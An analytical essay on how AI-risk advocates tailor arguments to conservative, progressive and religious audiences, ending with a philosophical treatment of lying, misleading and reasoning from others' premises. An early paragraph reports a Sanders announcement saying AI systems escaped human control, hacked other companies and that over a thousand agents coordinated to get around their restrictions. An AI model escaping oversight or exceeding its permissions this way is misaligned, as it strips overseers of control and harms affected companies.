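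In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's office, described the moratorium as a reasonable pause to ensure "the safety of humanity". A draft of the bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) lists two earlier warnings about AI among its grounds: the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence.

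By September, control had become the main argument. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI systems had escaped human control and hacked other companies. In the Hugging Face incident, more than a thousand OpenAI agents had coordinated to get around their restrictions. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and a push for international agreements. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders still denounced "Big Tech oligarchs", but jobs were no longer the focus.

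Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence drew support from people who fear AI catastrophe for the original reasons. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed it because he thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. The ban also doesn't fit the usual political divide. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon had already found common cause against data centres.

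### When the premise supports a different policy

AE Studio told conservatives that AI safety needs no slowdown, while Miller told them to shut down superintelligence worldwide. Both were addressing Republicans and appealed to protecting America, yet people who heard only one of them could come away supporting the opposite policy from those who heard only the other.

One way to test a translated premise is to ask whether a listener who believed it completely, and cared about nothing else in the advocate's case, would support what the advocate wants. The table applies this test to the main premises. Its middle column gives a policy that would satisfy someone who held only the premise in question.

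| Premise | Policy that would satisfy it | Policy the speaker wants |
|---|---|---|
| America must lead in AI (Rosenblatt) | Alignment research where it makes AI more capable | A large alignment programme, with no slowdown |
| AI tutors will teach leftist values (Miller) | Conservative tutors, or none in schools | A global shutdown |
| AI partners will replace spouses (Miller) | Limits on companion products | A global shutdown |
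| Machines will take every job (Miller) | A ban on AI that can replace workers in general | A global shutdown |
| Billionaires will take the gains (Sanders) | Taxes, public ownership or stronger unions | A moratorium on data centres |
| Companies can't control their AI (Sanders and Casar) | A ban until they can | A permanent ban |

The leadership premise holds only if the alignment tax is negative, meaning that safety makes systems better. Somebody who cares only about staying ahead would then support safety, but should choose speed if safety slows development. AE Studio's team seems to have recognized this, since they wrote in *Making a conservative case for alignment* that Republicans would not tolerate a significant tax. So the argument works only when companies already have a commercial reason to be careful, but government action matters most when they don't.

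Their other premise, preservation, is stronger. Somebody who wants to keep civilisation's achievements has a reason not to gamble with them, whether or not caution brings other advantages. That reason supports a slowdown at least as naturally as a research programme, so the assurance that no slowdown is necessary comes from the team's judgment about what is politically possible rather than from the value itself. Rosenblatt agreed with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, that trying to halt or slow AI would be like "ordering the tides to stop". AE Studio's pitch leaves the policy unchanged for an advocate who shares that judgment, but an advocate who thinks a slowdown is essential would be giving lawmakers a reason to refuse it by using the pitch.

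Most of Miller's premises fail in a different way, because someone could solve the problem each one raises and still build superintelligence. A company could offer a tutor that teaches Christian values and family life, and parents who had worried only about indoctrination would buy it. His argument about work is much stronger. If a general-purpose machine can take any job, then keeping jobs means not building the machine, or at least not using it. That is true even if engineers make the machine perfectly obedient, so the argument supports a ban more reliably than fear of extinction does.

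A ban justified by the threat to jobs would be harder to lift than the one the Future of Life Institute wants. Someone who fears for jobs would have no reason to accept a superintelligence just because it was safe, and might think it worse than a dangerous one that never works properly.

Some people who worry about losing control to AI, though, see the argument about work as part of that concern, so they can warn about jobs without changing the subject. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that more competent machines could outcompete people as workers and owners of capital until humans controlled few resources. It argues that this would be a more usual way for humans to lose power than intentional extermination.

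Sanders's premise about inequality passes the test only weakly. Ro Khanna, a progressive congressman from California, shares his concern for workers but doesn't want a moratorium. According to *'Slow this thing down'*, Khanna wants to "steer" AI and has suggested following Singapore's approach to data centres. Both positions are reasonable if the worry is who gets the money. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) similarly concludes that managing the dangers of AI will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. Taking power from the companies might slow them down, but a publicly owned laboratory could still build a superintelligence that nobody can control.

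The September ban fits its premise better but goes beyond it. In the announcement, Sanders objected to systems that humanity can't fully control. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, which fits the argument about control. The second covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, even if it is controllable. This fits the argument about jobs, which the announcement hardly mentions. The second definition may also cover systems that companies have already released. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president said that its new model might qualify as AGI.

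National security is the clearest example of one value being used to support different policies. AE Studio uses it to argue for leading the race safely. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* uses it to argue against trying to win, because the prospect of an American superintelligence that could disable China's nuclear deterrent might drive Beijing to extreme measures before the system was finished. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Republicans Need To Get A Superior AI Strategy* recommends a deal between Trump and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race too little to matter, in which case a patriot could support both the rules and winning the race. These disagreements are about facts: whether anyone can control a superintelligence, how far behind China is, and how Beijing would react.

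A mismatch matters less if everyone sees the policy as a first step. A Republican vote for alignment funding is useful even to people who want a ban. The mismatch becomes a problem when the next step contradicts what the advocate said. A lawmaker whom AE Studio persuaded in 2024 that alignment and innovation go together would have had good grounds to oppose Sanders's pause in 2026. Advocates can check for this problem early by asking a sympathetic listener whether they would still support the policy if it meant slowing down.

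## The case made to religious audiences

Most speakers can share values such as patriotism and concern for workers at least a little. But many premises of a religious appeal are beliefs about the world that are either true or false, such as the belief that God made human beings in his image. A secular advocate who tells a congregation this is asserting something the advocate thinks is false, while a liberal who praises the flag without much feeling is at worst exaggerating.

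An advocate who appeals to one religious belief also can't stop the listener from applying others. For example, a Christian who thinks God gave humans a special place in creation may also expect history to end with Christ's return, and may therefore doubt that a machine could end it first.

Many believers argue about AI from their own religious tradition. Secular organisations concerned about AI also pay or train believers to speak about it, and occasionally an outsider writes the religious argument for believers.

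### What the premises support

Christian writers on AI often return to three premises: humans bear God's image, God made them stewards of the earth, and worshipping something they have made is idolatry. All three appear in the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops.

The Vatican treats human intelligence as part of God's image and as a faculty of the whole person, tied to the body, other people and the search for God. It considers AI intelligent only in a functional sense, because AI performs tasks that people use their minds for. On this view, a machine could outperform people at every task without being worth more than they are. This is a strong reply to anyone who would welcome AI as humanity's successor. It also gives believers a reason to protect every human life, though secular listeners can reach the same conclusion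 simply by caring about people.

The same premise might lead a reader to conclude wrongly that AI can't take control of anything because it can't think. The Vatican wrote that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks "but not the ability to think". People who fear AI catastrophe worry about what a system does, and by the Vatican's own account a system can do a great deal without thinking. An advocate could explain this to Catholics without disputing any theology.

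The idolatry premise gives less support to a warning about catastrophe. The Vatican cautioned that people who turn to AI for meaning may make it a substitute for God, and that AI may be more tempting than older idols because it can speak, or seem to. But idolatry is a fault in the worshipper. A parish can avoid it by refusing to revere chatbots, and an engineer can build an uncontrollable machine without revering it. In the same passage the Vatican called AI "a pale reflection of humanity", which fits badly with a warning that AI will soon far exceed human abilities. Miller's description of superintelligence as a false god gave his audience little reason to think the project dangerous, though it did give them a reason to despise it.

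Stewardship fits the warning best. In Genesis, God puts humans in the garden to till it and keep it, and the Vatican's note reads this as both a call to develop science and technology and a duty of care. The note also quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy of people to transfer their responsibility to a machine. If God gave humans this task, they have no right to hand it to something they can't control, even if it would rule gently. A superintelligence that people could control might still count as a tool. Someone who accepted only the stewardship argument could therefore support a prohibition that ends once scientists know how to control such a system, which is close to what the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence calls for.

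The Vatican discussed extinction directly, but briefly and in a passage about war. It noted that some researchers see an "existential risk" in machines that can kill autonomously, and wrote that this danger "demands serious attention". In the next paragraph it called the misuse of AI by malicious people the more immediate and pressing concern. An advocate who quotes only the remark about existential risk to a Catholic audience would overstate the church's position at the time.

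### Believers speaking for themselves

The pope has since given the subject more weight with *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from the pope and ranks above a note from Vatican departments. Leo XIV signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical in which Leo XIII defended workers during the Industrial Revolution. The date ties AI to the church's teaching on labour, which is much older than the worry about superintelligence.

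American Christians who campaign on AI also tend to start from concerns they already had. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025) describes Catholics, evangelicals and Baptists who fear for children, families and jobs. Michael Grayston, a pastor in Texas, worries that a teenager in a crisis will confide in a chatbot and grow more isolated. Michael Baggot, a Catholic priest and professor in Rome, objects to the industry's plan to displace workers, because the church values work for the inner growth and community ties it fosters as well as for what it produces. He doesn't think giving displaced workers money and telling them to get out of the way is enough. Baggot isn't hostile to the technology, and advises the makers of a chatbot that answers questions about Catholicism.

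Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Brad Littlejohn run the Faith Family Technology network, a weekly meeting of policy writers, technologists, academics and leaders from many religions. According to Chow, its members circulated letters against federal efforts to override state AI laws, talked privately with the team behind Steve Bannon's podcast, and helped shape the final text of Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions.

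Religious advocates are sincere and have the kind of influence that secular advocates would like to have, but they have mostly used it to protect children and preserve state laws. A secular advocate who wants a ban on superintelligence can find allies among them for particular bills, but would still have to persuade them of the larger danger.

Advocacy groups are already involved in religious appeals about AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which Chow describes as a nonprofit focused on AI safety, hosts a letter from faith leaders that urged Congress not to override state laws. Chow counts 43 faith leaders behind it, and the signatories include Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, the leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government and a rabbi. The group's spokesman told Chow that faith leaders have a real impact on members of Congress who are guided by their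 faith, especially on the right. That is a reason for the group to choose faith leaders as messengers, whatever those leaders believe.

Believers who have considered the risk of extinction disagree about it. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* collected the views of several British Christians in science and ministry. John Wyatt thought talk of extinction "overblown", though he expected that powerful AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. Gavin Merrifield, who leads the group Christians in Science, was suspicious of companies that became cautious just as their share prices looked shaky. Two others compared the race to build AI to the Tower of Babel, the biblical story of people who overreach by building a tower to heaven.

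The biophysicist David Watts went furthest, calling the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth that rests on a materialist worldview. A religious premise can undermine the warning, because someone who thinks that minds depend on souls may see no reason to expect engineers to produce a superhuman one. The reply, already given to readers of the Vatican's note, is that a system's abilities can make it dangerous even if it has no soul.

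Two Catholic specialists in AI quoted that month were more receptive. The journalist Gina Christian (2026) reported in *Experts* that they thought the industry's calls for a slowdown were worth heeding.

Other believers take warnings of an AI catastrophe as confirmation of prophecy. Higgins (2026), in *AI Has a God Problem*, describes a Baptist pastor in South Carolina who preached on AI and the end times to a congregation of about 150. The pastor told him that the more people predict doom, the more others say "the preacher must have been right". Listeners who think this way may pray or repent, and may see little point in a treaty to prevent what they believe God has foretold.

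### Money and training from secular groups

The Future of Life Institute, which is not a religious organisation, has a programme for working with religions. In explaining the programme, it complains that people with "extremely unrepresentative beliefs" are making momentous decisions about the future of life. A secular person can sincerely make this argument, because it doesn't require any religion to be true, only that religious people should have a say in decisions that affect them. It therefore resembles the argument that nobody should impose a gamble on people who never agreed to it.

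The Future of Life Institute offered grants of $30,000 to $300,000, up to $1.5 million in total, in its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, and has since chosen 16 projects. They include a declaration by scholars in the Middle East and North Africa on Islamic principles for AI, a consensus statement on Hindu perspectives, and a programme to inform Reform Jewish rabbis. One grant supports a Catholic event in Washington to celebrate "Magnificent Humanity", the English title of Leo's encyclical. Another, for a project on AI by Latter-day Saints, has a recommended amount of $174,000, according to the institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026).

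The institute required applicants to name moral "red lines" that AI must not cross, but let each group choose its own. Recipients can't spend the money on lobbying. The institute isn't dictating anyone's theology on these terms, and the projects it chose have a lot of freedom. None of their summaries mentions extinction, and they mention child safety, family, human dignity and social justice far more often than the loss of control. One exception is a network of about 350 churches in more than 120 countries, which plans to set red lines and press for global rules on the risks of advanced AI.

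The institute did influence the outcome through selection. In its request, it described a corporate race to build systems that erode human control, told religious groups that now was the time to "step up", and referred applicants to its own position on AI so they could judge whether they agreed with it. It also asked what religious traditions teach about handing decisions to machines that "lack a soul". A theologian who considered superintelligence a good use of God-given talents would have had little reason to apply. The resulting statements will be sincere, but they will not be a fair sample of religious views on AI.

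Religious funders can be more prescriptive than the secular institute. The University of Notre Dame's Institute for Ethics and the Common Good uses Lilly Endowment money to award grants for teaching about faith and AI, and all recipients work within one framework of Christian values: dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency. But the Notre Dame institute is asking Christians to apply values that it holds itself, and it states those values in the framework's name.

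Training goes further than grants because the trainer supplies some of the words. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) announces a programme, supported by the Future of Life Institute, to produce curricula, discussion guides and short videos for clergy. The programme began with evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. The organisers describe "translating" questions of safety and wellbeing into material that clergy can teach and adapt, and grounding AI ethics in religious values to promote "understanding and adoption".

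At least at first, ideas in this programme pass only from safety researchers to congregations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* lists broader goals, including asking how each tradition's ethical guidance applies to AI. The organisers also have believers to correct them. The institute's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* lists 15 members, among them people from an Islamic centre, the evangelical Wheaton College and Notre Dame. The curriculum could reflect what Muslims and evangelicals think if these members can change its content as well as check its vocabulary. Otherwise it will be a secular argument with verses added.

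Riki Parikh, another member, comes from the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group with its own campaign for clergy. A preview version of the group's *Faith Leaders for Secure AI* tells pastors, "Ezekiel was appointed to his post. So were you." In the Bible, God appoints the prophet Ezekiel as a watchman and holds him responsible if he sees danger coming and fails to warn the people. The story suits the campaign unusually well because it gives believers a duty to warn others before harm arrives, but it doesn't help them judge whether the danger is real. The Alliance assures pastors that they don't need to be experts on AI. That is fair if they are speaking about what a person is or what work is for, but to warn people of a danger, they need to be able to recognise it.

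The Alliance also offers a handbook with "sermon starters" and a benediction. Congregations will take these as their pastor's own words. The campaign does at least have a believer behind it, since Grayston, the Texas pastor who worries about isolated teenagers, is a founding voice.

Some people belong both to a religious community and to the community concerned about AI risk, so they don't need arguments reframed for them and can judge an argument by the standards of either. Christians for Impact's *For Such a Time as This*, for example, advertises an event on Christians and AI risk, run by a Christian nonprofit whose website also explains effective altruism.

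### The evangelical letter to Trump

The best-known religious appeal about AI in the United States is an open letter that the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent to Trump in May 2025. It combined believers' own convictions with outside help. Both men were plausible messengers, since Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's first inauguration and Moore had served on an evangelical board for his 2016 campaign. Perrigo reported in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that representatives of the Future of Life Institute shared the letter with journalists. The full text, the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), is on one of the institute's websites with a form for more signatures, and it doesn't name a drafter.

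The signatories called Trump "the AI President" and said that Divine Providence had made him the world's leader on AI. They asked him to create an advisory council, or assign an existing body, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They wanted the country to develop tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also wrote that they didn't want the AI revolution to slow down and that America had to win the race: "There is no alternative. We must win."

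The letter contains little religious argument about AI. The signatories didn't mention idolatry, stewardship or God's image. They mentioned "profound theological and ethical questions" without saying what these were, and defended religion as wisdom built up over centuries, which nonreligious people can also value. To support their claims about the danger, they relied on AI researchers, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman. Their most explicit theological claim was that God had positioned Trump for "such a time as this", a phrase from the book of Esther. The letter is therefore a better example of choosing a messenger than of moral reframing, because it relies on the signatories' standing with the president to persuade.

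The two demands are compatible only if America can win the race without building machines that nobody knows how to control. The signatories evidently think it can, and a country could certainly lead the world in medical AI while refusing to build such machines. But if a president's advisers told him that China was about to build one, he might have to choose between the demands. If he took "we must win" as the main point, he would try to build the machine before China did, and he could point to the words "no alternative" as justification.

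Journalists emphasized different parts of the message. Fox News opened its story with the leaders' praise for Trump and their request that he develop AI responsibly, while Perrigo opened with the dangers of out-of-control AI and automated labour. Both quoted the other part further down. The institute was selective too when it later gave applicants for its religious grants an example of a red line. It quoted the sentence about machines that nobody knows how to control and left out the one about winning.

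For the institute, that sentence may have justified the rest of the letter. The signatories endorsed a limit that the White House had shown no interest in, and Moore later joined the institute's call for a prohibition on superintelligence. This suggests that supporting the race in the letter did not stop him from backing limits later, though it may have constrained other signatories.

### AI companies ask too

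Companies that build AI have also sought out religious leaders. Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited about 20 Christian theologians, academics and venture capitalists to a two-day meeting at its headquarters in March 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI then attended a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York with Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox, Latter-day Saint and other representatives, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*. The organisers hope for norms that companies would follow.

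Critics disagreed about the motive. Brian Boyd, the Future of Life Institute's U.S. faith liaison, saw it as partly public relations and partly earnest questioning. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called it a distraction at best. The Christian Daily International opinion piece *Beware of trusting AI, we cannot afford to outsource our thinking* argues that how Anthropic consulted religious leaders matters more than what it asked them.

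Religious groups can give sincere answers that still suit whoever asked the question, because of what the question assumes. A company that asks how its AI should behave assumes that it will build the AI. Dylan Baker, an engineer at a research institute critical of the industry, made this objection to the roundtable and wanted people to ask whether to build these systems at all. The institute's grant programme asks religious groups which lines AI must never cross, which assumes that such lines exist.

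Staff at AI companies can also appeal to the same religious values as people who warn about those companies. Deseret News (2026) describes a session in which Christians talked with Chloe Lubinski, a Christian who works at Anthropic as a spiritual director, about how to meet AI with courage and faith instead of fear. The question is natural for Christians because the New Testament often contrasts faith with fear. But it puts anyone who warns about extinction at a disadvantage from the start, unless somebody points out that refusing to build a dangerous machine can also take courage.

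### A chatbot to play the Antichrist

Outsiders seldom write the religious argument entirely by themselves, but an agnostic with a Christian upbringing did so on a forum for effective altruists. The writer wanted a quick way to win Christian support for regulating AI, and proposed persuading Christians that unaligned AI is the Antichrist, a deceiver who claims to be Jesus. The aim was to make them resist befriending it or falling in love with it.

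As an example, the poster used Character.AI, a service for making chatbot characters, to build one that met the description. The poster hoped the Vatican would hear of it and warn priests, and asked Christian readers to alert their pastors.

The argument is bad even for someone who accepts every word of the Bible. The chatbot claimed to be Jesus because its maker designed it to, so the claim was not a sign of anything or evidence about superintelligence. The maker also placed the Antichrist in the Book of Revelation, where the word never appears. The word comes from the letters of John, although many Christians identify the figure with a beast in Revelation. A believer who knew this would trust the rest of the argument less.

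Christians on the forum politely discouraged the poster. One, who grew up evangelical and became Catholic, said this framing would have made them less likely to take AI risk seriously. Many evangelicals have heard such predictions from their own communities and learned to distrust the people who make them. This reader also thought it dishonest to steer religious beliefs one doesn't share in a convenient direction, and expected thoughtful Christians, the ones most worth persuading, to notice. Another pointed out that Christians who focus on the end times expect a battle with a personal Satan, but would see a killer AI as an impersonal force, like a meteor. The poster promised to seriously consider abandoning the approach.

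This was one person's idea and the forum didn't adopt it, so it is poor evidence of how people who worry about AI treat believers. But it illustrates why the image of the Antichrist gives a listener no reason to join either side, since it can identify either one as the enemy. Chow reports that the investor Peter Thiel has suggested in lectures that the Antichrist might gain power by exploiting opposition to AI. On that reading, the people asking for regulation are the ones to fear.

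### When reframed messages provoke anger

A few forum comments can't show how believers in general respond. *Putting morality to work*, a University of Delaware dissertation, is more systematic, though its subject is health. It surveyed self-identified Christian conservatives to see whether moral reframing could increase their support for COVID-19 boosters and safe sex education, and what kind of thinking the messages prompted. In some cases, reframed messages may have made people angrier and more inclined to argue back.

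The suggested explanation is that a moral foundation the audience scores highly on may be a poor proxy for the moral convictions behind its opposition. A parent who believes that sex education corrupts children may score highly on purity, but a message that praises sex education as pure contradicts that belief, and the parent could well feel that a stranger is using their own morality against them.

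The dissertation presents this only as a possible limit on reframing, and it concerns things that many participants already opposed. Most congregations have no settled conviction about superintelligence, so an advocate who warns them about it is asking them to oppose something new. Anger therefore seems less likely, at least at first. It would be more likely if the advocate asked a church to give up a tool it already uses to reach people, or contradicted its members' beliefs about the soul or the end of the world.

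### What religious texts say about adapting a message

Religions have had to address unfamiliar audiences for much longer than political campaigners have, and their scriptures discuss how to do it. The passage Christians cite most often is 1 Corinthians 9:19-23, where Paul writes that he became like a Jew to win Jews, like someone outside the Jewish law to win those outside it, and weak to win the weak, and that he became "all things to all people" so that he might save some.

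Paul limits how far he will adapt to an audience. He says he lives like people outside the Jewish law, but adds that he remains under the law of Christ. In the surrounding chapters he is discussing conduct, such as whether to eat meat offered to idols, and he says that he does everything for the sake of the gospel. He would change his habits to suit his listeners, but not the message, which he believed and wanted them to believe. In his second letter to the Corinthians he renounces deception and refuses to distort the word of God.

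Paul's speech in Athens, in Acts 17, comes closer to moral reframing. He starts from an altar the Athenians had dedicated to an unknown god and quotes one of their own poets, who wrote that humans are God's offspring. He then argues that God's offspring shouldn't imagine God as an image of gold, silver or stone. The Vatican quotes this speech in its passage on AI and idolatry. Paul accepted the premise he took from his listeners, though he understood it in his own way. He also told them about the resurrection, which some of them laughed at.

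A Christian who worries about AI can follow Paul's example fairly easily. So can a secular advocate who looks for beliefs they share with a congregation, such as that it is wrong to gamble with other people's children. Paul's example doesn't help an atheist advocate who tells a congregation that superintelligence offends God.

Islamic sources address the related problem of whether listeners can understand a message. The Quran says in 14:4 that God sent every messenger with the language of his own people, and a saying of Ali, Muhammad's cousin and son-in-law, advises teachers to speak to people in terms they can grasp, so that they don't reject God and his messenger. These texts favour training imams to explain AI in their own terms, as the programme in San Francisco and Seattle intends. They are about making a true message clear, and don't suggest changing the reasons for it.

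The Buddhist idea of skilful means allows more. In the Lotus Sutra, a father sees that his house is on fire, but his children are too absorbed in their games to leave. He calls out that the toy carts they have always wanted are outside, and they run out. He then gives each of them a much finer cart than he had promised. The Buddha asks whether the father lied. His disciple Shariputra answers that he did not, and would not have even if he had given them nothing, because he meant to save their lives.

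The father in this story could see the fire, and he was talking to children too young to understand it. An advocate who is certain that AI will kill everyone might identify with him, but informed people dispute the advocate's estimate of the danger, and a congregation is mostly adults who can weigh it.

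## Arguing from values the speaker does not hold

An advocate who wouldn't trick adults, as the father in the Lotus Sutra tricked his children, still has to decide how much to tell them. Suppose that Dana doesn't believe in God and fears that a superintelligence will kill everyone. She tells a Baptist congregation that building a godlike machine is idolatry, and asks its members to press Congress for a prohibition. She could do this in at least five ways:

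- She shares the value but ranks it low: "People shouldn't bow down to things they have made, and I think this machine would tempt us to."
- She disowns the belief: "I don't share your faith, but as I read the first commandment, it forbids this."
- She says nothing about her own view: "The first commandment says to have no other gods. Some engineers talk as if they were building one. A church that takes the commandment seriously should oppose them."
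- She claims the belief: "God forbids this, and that is why I came."
- She hides her backer: an advocacy group wrote her talk and paid her fare, and she doesn't mention it.

| What Dana does | False by her own lights | Implied | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the value but ranks it low | Nothing | That this reason weighs heavily with her | Her fear of extinction |
| Disowns the belief | Nothing, if she thinks the commandment does forbid it | That she knows the faith well enough to judge | Her fear of extinction, unless she adds it |
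| Says nothing about her own view | Nothing | That she is a Christian and came for this reason | Her unbelief and her fear of extinction |
| Claims the belief | That God forbids it, and that this is why she came | That she speaks as one of them | Her fear of extinction |
| Hides her backer | Nothing, unless somebody asks and she denies it | That she came on her own account | Who paid her and what they want |

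Dana could hide a backer while doing any of the other four things, and so could a devout Baptist who believed every word of the talk.

The wording needs care even when Dana shares the value. To the congregation, "idolatry" means an offence against God, but Dana can only mean something like servility. If she uses the word without explaining this, she and her listeners will seem to agree more than they do.

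A speaker who admits she doesn't share her audience's beliefs can still be dishonest. Suppose Dana tells the congregation she is an atheist. If she has noticed that people can build a dangerous machine without worshipping it but doesn't say so, she is still telling them something she doesn't believe about their own religion.

### Lying and misleading

The philosopher Jennifer Saul examined the distinction between lying and deliberately misleading in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). Roughly, people lie when they say something they believe to be false in a setting where others rely on them to tell the truth. They deliberately mislead when they say only things they believe but intend the listener to reach a false conclusion.

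Dana lies when she claims a belief she doesn't hold. If she says "God forbids this", she is lying even if God does forbid it, because she doesn't believe it. She can claim the belief without saying "I believe", because changing "the commandment says" to "God forbids" turns a report of other people's religion into a statement of her own.

Saul argues that misleading is generally no better than lying, though many people think it is. In one of her examples, a man who wants to kill a guest with a severe peanut allergy cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks whether he put peanuts in the food, he truthfully says no. Nobody would think better of him for avoiding the lie. Saul does allow that choosing to mislead instead of lying can tell us something about a person's character.

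By this reasoning, if Dana says nothing about her own beliefs but means the audience to take her for a Christian, her talk is not better than the lie merely because every sentence in it is true. If she didn't think about what they would assume, she was careless, not deceitful. But she chose this argument because her listeners are Christians, so she probably did think about it.

Everybody in a used-car lot is on guard, so a seller who misleads buyers has some defense in saying that they drew the conclusion themselves and could have asked. That defense is weaker for a visitor who quotes Exodus in a church without believing it, because her listeners have much less reason to check.

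In *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), the legal scholar and political philosopher Micah Schwartzman sets out a standard for judges that also helps here. He separates sincerity from candour. Sincere speakers don't knowingly say things they think are false or seriously misleading, and candid speakers also volunteer more of what they think. Schwartzman considers candour desirable in a judge but requires only sincerity. By that standard, Dana may leave out a good deal as long as the gaps don't seriously mislead, and whether they do depends on what her audience will assume.

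### Arguing from other people's premises

Arguing from a belief one rejects isn't dishonest in itself. John Locke described the practice in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) as the argument ad hominem, by which he meant pressing someone with "consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". The phrase now usually means attacking a person instead of an argument.

An argument like this can show listeners that their principle and their present opinion are inconsistent. A Baptist who accepted Dana's reasoning could then oppose the machine or reinterpret the commandment. Locke pointed out that showing someone else to be wrong doesn't make the speaker right, and he thought that only proofs drawn from the evidence could instruct people. Dana has such evidence, for instance about how little engineers understand the systems they build. If she leaves it out, the congregation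 may agree with her and still know nothing about the danger she thinks it is in.

The American political philosopher John Rawls set rules for this practice. He wanted citizens of different faiths to justify basic laws to one another by public reason, which means arguing from premises they accept and think others could reasonably accept. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) describes two other ways of talking that can support public reason. In declaration, people explain how their own religion or philosophy leads them to endorse democratic principles. In conjecture, people start from what they take to be someone else's basic beliefs and try to show that those beliefs support democratic principles too. For example, someone might suggest to believers that religious toleration is a limit God sets on human liberty. The speaker offers this as something the believers could assert,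 without asserting it personally.

Rawls insisted that conjecture be "sincere and not manipulative". Speakers must openly explain their intentions and state that they don't assert the premises. Their purpose should be to clear up a misunderstanding, which may be partly their own. Dana follows these rules only if she says she doesn't hold the belief and explains why she has come. If she says nothing about herself, she isn't reasoning from conjecture, even if she uses nearly the same words.

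Rawls's account doesn't fully fit a campaign about AI. He wanted conjecture to help people see that their faith is compatible with constitutional democracy, while Dana wants a particular law. He also thought that separate arguments for separate audiences could not replace a shared one, because giving justifications to groups "here and there until all are covered" would not supply a public basis for a law.

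Rawls allowed religious arguments in political debate, provided that someone offered proper political reasons for the same conclusion in due course. He left open whether this had to happen on the same day, but he required good faith. Dana can meet the condition in one sentence by saying that AI could kill everyone, which is a reason any citizen can weigh and also the claim she most wants people to believe.

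In *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012), Schwartzman defended conjecture against the objections that it is insincere, that it amounts to cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to say what a faith implies.

The insincerity objection can apply even when speakers disclose that they don't hold the values they argue from. Billingham's *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* discusses a version from the philosopher Jonathan Quong, who holds that citizens may sincerely support a law only if they think others are also justified in endorsing it. Someone who thinks a religion is false will think that arguments from it don't justify anything. So if two people back the same law for incompatible religious reasons, each must regard the other as unjustified, and Quong thinks neither can sincerely support it.

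Billingham replies that people can have good reasons that rest on beliefs someone else considers false. In his example, Charles doesn't eat pork because he accepts the authority of the Torah. Deborah rejects its authority, but she can see that Charles has a reason to avoid pork, given what he believes. Billingham also points out that Aristotle was justified in believing that the sun orbits the earth, given the information he had.

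This seems right, and Quong's objection is weaker against Dana anyway. She thinks everybody, Baptists included, has a sound reason to want a prohibition, because they could die, but she isn't giving them that reason.

Billingham's reply does limit what Dana can do. He judges what people are justified in believing only after correcting obvious mistakes in their reasoning and adding information they could easily get. He also thinks it is manipulative to rely on information one knows is false. If a member of the congregation supports a ban because a chatbot has claimed to be Jesus, and Dana knows that its maker designed it to say that, she has to tell them.

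Suppose we change Billingham's example so that Deborah sells beef, and she reminds Charles of the Torah's ban on pork as he looks at some on the next stall. Her reminder is true, and he has good reason to act on it. He would still want to know that she sells beef, because she may gain if he passes up the pork.

### When silence misleads

People usually leave out most of their reasons, and nobody minds. Speakers mislead by leaving out their own reasons when listeners would assume the stated reason is theirs and would care to learn that it isn't. A defence lawyer doesn't mislead a jury by keeping her private opinion to herself, because jurors know she is paid to argue. Someone who mostly worries about rats but campaigns against litter by talking about ugly streets gives a slightly false impression, though few people would care.

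Dana's silence about her own beliefs is misleading because visitors who quote scripture to a congregation usually believe it, and the members have good reasons to care whether she does. They may think that an AI expert who shares their faith has found a conflict between AI and that faith, and give her reading of the commandment more weight than it deserves. They may also want to know how long she will be their ally, since she might drop her objection as soon as engineers learned to control a superintelligence.

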